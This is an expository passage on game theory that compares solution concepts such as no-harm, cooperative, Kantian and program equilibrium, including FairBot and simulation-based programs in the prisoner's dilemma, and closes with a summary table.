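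Without the principle, looking ahead does not guarantee an efficient outcome. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's examples, the four outcomes are (4, 3), (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Players who start at (1, 4) and care only about themselves end up at (3, 2), although both prefer (4, 3). The principle keeps them at (1, 4), which is efficient but worse for player 1 than (3, 2) or (4, 3). Under the theorem, players therefore keep any advantage they have at the start, as long as the starting point is efficient.

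### Cooperative and Kantian equilibrium

Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, consider the best payoff each player could get from any strategy if the other player chose a best response to it. A perfect cooperative equilibrium gives each player at least this payoff, and therefore at least as much as any Nash equilibrium would.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to confess, so the benchmark is four years for each suspect. Deny/Deny and Confess/Confess both meet it. To narrow the choice, Rong and Halpern take the smaller of the two players' margins over their benchmarks and select the profile where it is largest. That margin is three years for Deny/Deny and zero for Confess/Confess, so this *max-perfect* version selects Deny/Deny.

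In the battle of the sexes, each player's benchmark is 3, and no profile gives both players 3, so there is no perfect cooperative equilibrium. A max-perfect cooperative equilibrium always exists, because the margin over the benchmarks can be negative, and at least one such equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In this game the smallest possible shortfall is 1. Meeting at the football match and meeting at the concert both achieve it, so the concept doesn't determine the players' payoffs.

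Perfect cooperative equilibrium fits some behaviour that Nash equilibrium does not. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If the claims differ, both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for the person who claimed it and minus $2 for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, but both claiming $100 is a perfect cooperative equilibrium. Rong and Halpern cite a contest among members of the Game Theory Society in which 37 of 51 entrants claimed $90 or more and only 3 claimed $2. Their explanation is that someone who deviates may face a best response later, though they acknowledge that a game played once has no later rounds.

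John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium replaces the other player's response with a moral test. Each player asks whether they would want everyone to make the same change in strategy, rather than whether to change alone. When both suspects apply this test to denying and confessing, both deny, as superrational players would.

Roemer's multiplicative version also covers players who differ. Each asks whether they would want everyone to multiply their effort by the same factor. Suppose two neighbours spend $x_1$ and $x_2$ hours on a shared garden, and their payoffs are

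$$u_1 = (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12 x_1^2, \qquad u_2 = 4(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac12 x_2^2.$$

In the Nash equilibrium, the two people work 1 and 4 hours and get payoffs of 4.5 and 12. In the Kantian equilibrium, they work 3 and 6 hours and get 4.5 and 18. At that point, neither would want both to work 10 percent more, or 10 percent less.

This outcome is efficient because each neighbour benefits from the other's work. If a rival plan multiplies their hours by different factors, the neighbour with the larger factor would prefer that both use it, since the other would then work more while their own hours stayed the same. But neither neighbour gains when both multiply their hours by the same factor, so the rival plan must leave this neighbour worse off than the original outcome. If the rival plan uses the same factor for both, neither gains. No rival plan can therefore help one neighbour without hurting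 the other. The argument fails if nobody works. Multiplying zero hours by any factor gives zero, so two idle neighbours are also in a Kantian equilibrium, but an inefficient one.

### Programs that read each other

Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of a choice. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a strategy. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a Nash equilibrium in programs.

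Strategic independence thus holds for the programs but not for the choices they make. If player 1 had submitted different code, player 2's program would have read it and might have chosen differently. This link is causal, so the objection to Frahm's and Fourny's counterfactuals doesn't apply.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, denies if the other program is an exact copy of itself and confesses otherwise. Two copies both deny, so each suspect serves one year. If one suspect submits any other program, CliqueBot confesses and that suspect serves at least four years, so the pair of copies is an equilibrium. But this cooperation is fragile, because CliqueBot and a slightly different version of it will confess against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

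FairBot checks the other program's behaviour instead of its wording. It denies if it can prove that the other program will deny against it, and confesses otherwise. Two FairBots deny against each other, although the reasoning seems circular because each must prove that the other will find a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows this using Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot denies against FairBot. The code guarantees that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove this conditional can also prove $P$. Both programs therefore find a proof and deny. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never denies against a program that confesses, so no program playing against FairBot can get its owner a sentence of less than a year.

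Proofs about complicated code may be impractical, so in 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that denies at once with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one denies at once, and all the earlier ones copy that answer. A suspect who submits a program that always confesses expects $4(1-\varepsilon)$ years instead of one, so cooperation is an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most ¾.

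With three players, each program simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go.

### Many equilibria again

Program equilibrium allows cooperation but does not make it the only solution. Cooper and colleagues restate Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which applies when the available programs always finish and each randomises independently. Under this theorem, a list of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some combination of mixed strategies produces it and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible.

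The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program plays its part of the agreed profile if it recognises the others. If one player submits a different program, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff, so nobody gains by deviating.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is four years in prison. Two programs that always confess are still an equilibrium, as are two that each confess half the time, which gives each suspect an expected two and a half years. In one lopsided equilibrium, player 2's program always denies and player 1's confesses with probability ¾, provided each recognises the other. Player 1 expects three months in prison and player 2 expects four years. Player 2 can't do better with different code, because player 1's program would then confess for certain. This outcome is efficient, but player 2 does no better than if both confessed.

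Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs with shared random numbers can reach any feasible payoffs strictly above each player's minimax payoff, including payoffs that need correlated choices. Without shared random numbers, such programs can't reach all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows. Which equilibria they can reach is an open question, but the limit is unrelated to efficiency.

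In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study selection with replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They find that this process can select cooperative equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma. They also vary how much a program learns about its opponent, from the exact code to nothing, which is the ordinary game. In their experiments, more transparency raised both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much the dynamics selected.

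Suppose a share $x$ of a population submits FairBot and the rest always confess. A FairBot's owner expects $4 - 3x$ years in prison and a confessor expects 4, so FairBot does better at any positive share and cooperation can spread. Mutual confession resembles the bad equilibrium of the win-win game, which lasts only while nobody plays anything else.

Adding a program that always denies makes cooperation less secure. This program does as well as FairBot when there are no confessors, so it can become common by chance. Once it is more than three times as common as FairBot, confessors do better than FairBots and can spread again. The outcome of this kind of selection depends on which programs are available and where the population starts.

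### Improving an outcome without choosing it

The folk theorem also leaves room for players to disagree about what would happen without an agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use joint commitments to avoid this problem. Their players agree to replace the game with one that has the same strategic structure but in which each outcome is better for them. One of their examples is a version of chicken.

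| Chicken with an extra option | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving is always better. But conceding becomes useful if the players can also make binding payments. They agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" and then carry out whatever actions and payments turn each original payoff $v$ into $\tfrac12 v + \tfrac52$. For instance, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", they play Dare/Concede and player 1 pays 3 to player 2. The payoffs are then (5, 3) instead of (5, 1).

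The four outcomes become (−2, −2), (5, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 4). This rescaling of each player's payoffs doesn't change their incentives, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players will play the new game as they would have played the old one. Both can then accept the agreement even if each expects to be the one who dares. The agreement doesn't guarantee efficiency, since two players who both write "dare" still get −2 each, and it doesn't determine who gives way. The players may also disagree about which replacement game to adopt, because some replacements favour player 1 and others player 2.

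*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem with payments that players promise before a game. Choosing among the improvements resembles the battle of the sexes, because every player wants an agreement but also wants a larger share of the gain. The paper suggests a default, such as an equal split, for players who fail to agree, but this settles the choice only because somebody has picked the default beforehand.

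### How the models compare

In the table, "efficient" means efficient among all the outcomes of the game unless it states otherwise, and "unique" refers to payoffs.

| Model | What replaces independence | Exists? | Efficient? | Unique? | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frahm's rational solution | A response rule that the players foresee | Not always | In the available set | For each rule | Deny/Deny |
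| Superrationality | Everyone chooses alike | In symmetric games | Not always | Yes | Deny/Deny |
| Perfect prediction | Earlier players foresee later choices | Yes, without ties | Yes | Yes | First player confesses, second denies |
| Perfect transparency | Correct prediction in every possible case | Not always | Yes | Yes | Deny/Deny |
| No-harm | Turns, with a ban on settling where others lose | Yes | Yes, without ties | For each starting point and order of turns | Deny/Deny from Confess/Confess; other starting points stand |
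| Perfect cooperative | The other best-responds to a deviation | Not always | At least one, if any exist | No | Deny/Deny and Confess/Confess, among others |
| Max-perfect cooperative | The same, with the largest shared margin | Yes | At least one | No | Deny/Deny |
| Kantian (multiplicative) | Everyone scales effort together | Yes, if only with zero effort | If all efforts are positive and each helps the others | No | Deny/Deny in the simple version |
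| Program equilibrium | Programs read each other | Yes, with finitely many programs and mixing | No | No | Deny/Deny, Confess/Confess and many others |

Efficiency comes from testing a profile against changes that several players make together. Fourny's procedure compares whole profiles, and the no-harm rules let players leave a bad profile through a series of moves. Program equilibrium has the most solid link between choices, but it tests only one player's change of program at a time, so it also allows inefficient outcomes.

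To give a unique outcome, a model needs some way to settle conflicts between the players. In the battle of the sexes, perfect prediction selects the favourite event of whoever moves first. The starting point and the order of turns settle the conflict in the no-harm model, and the response rule settles it in Frahm's. Perfect transparency has no such way to separate the players and gives no solution, while the max-perfect cooperative equilibrium allows both events. Without a coin toss that both players can see, no efficient outcome of this game treats them alike, so a model that selects just one must rely on an asymmetry outside the payoffs.
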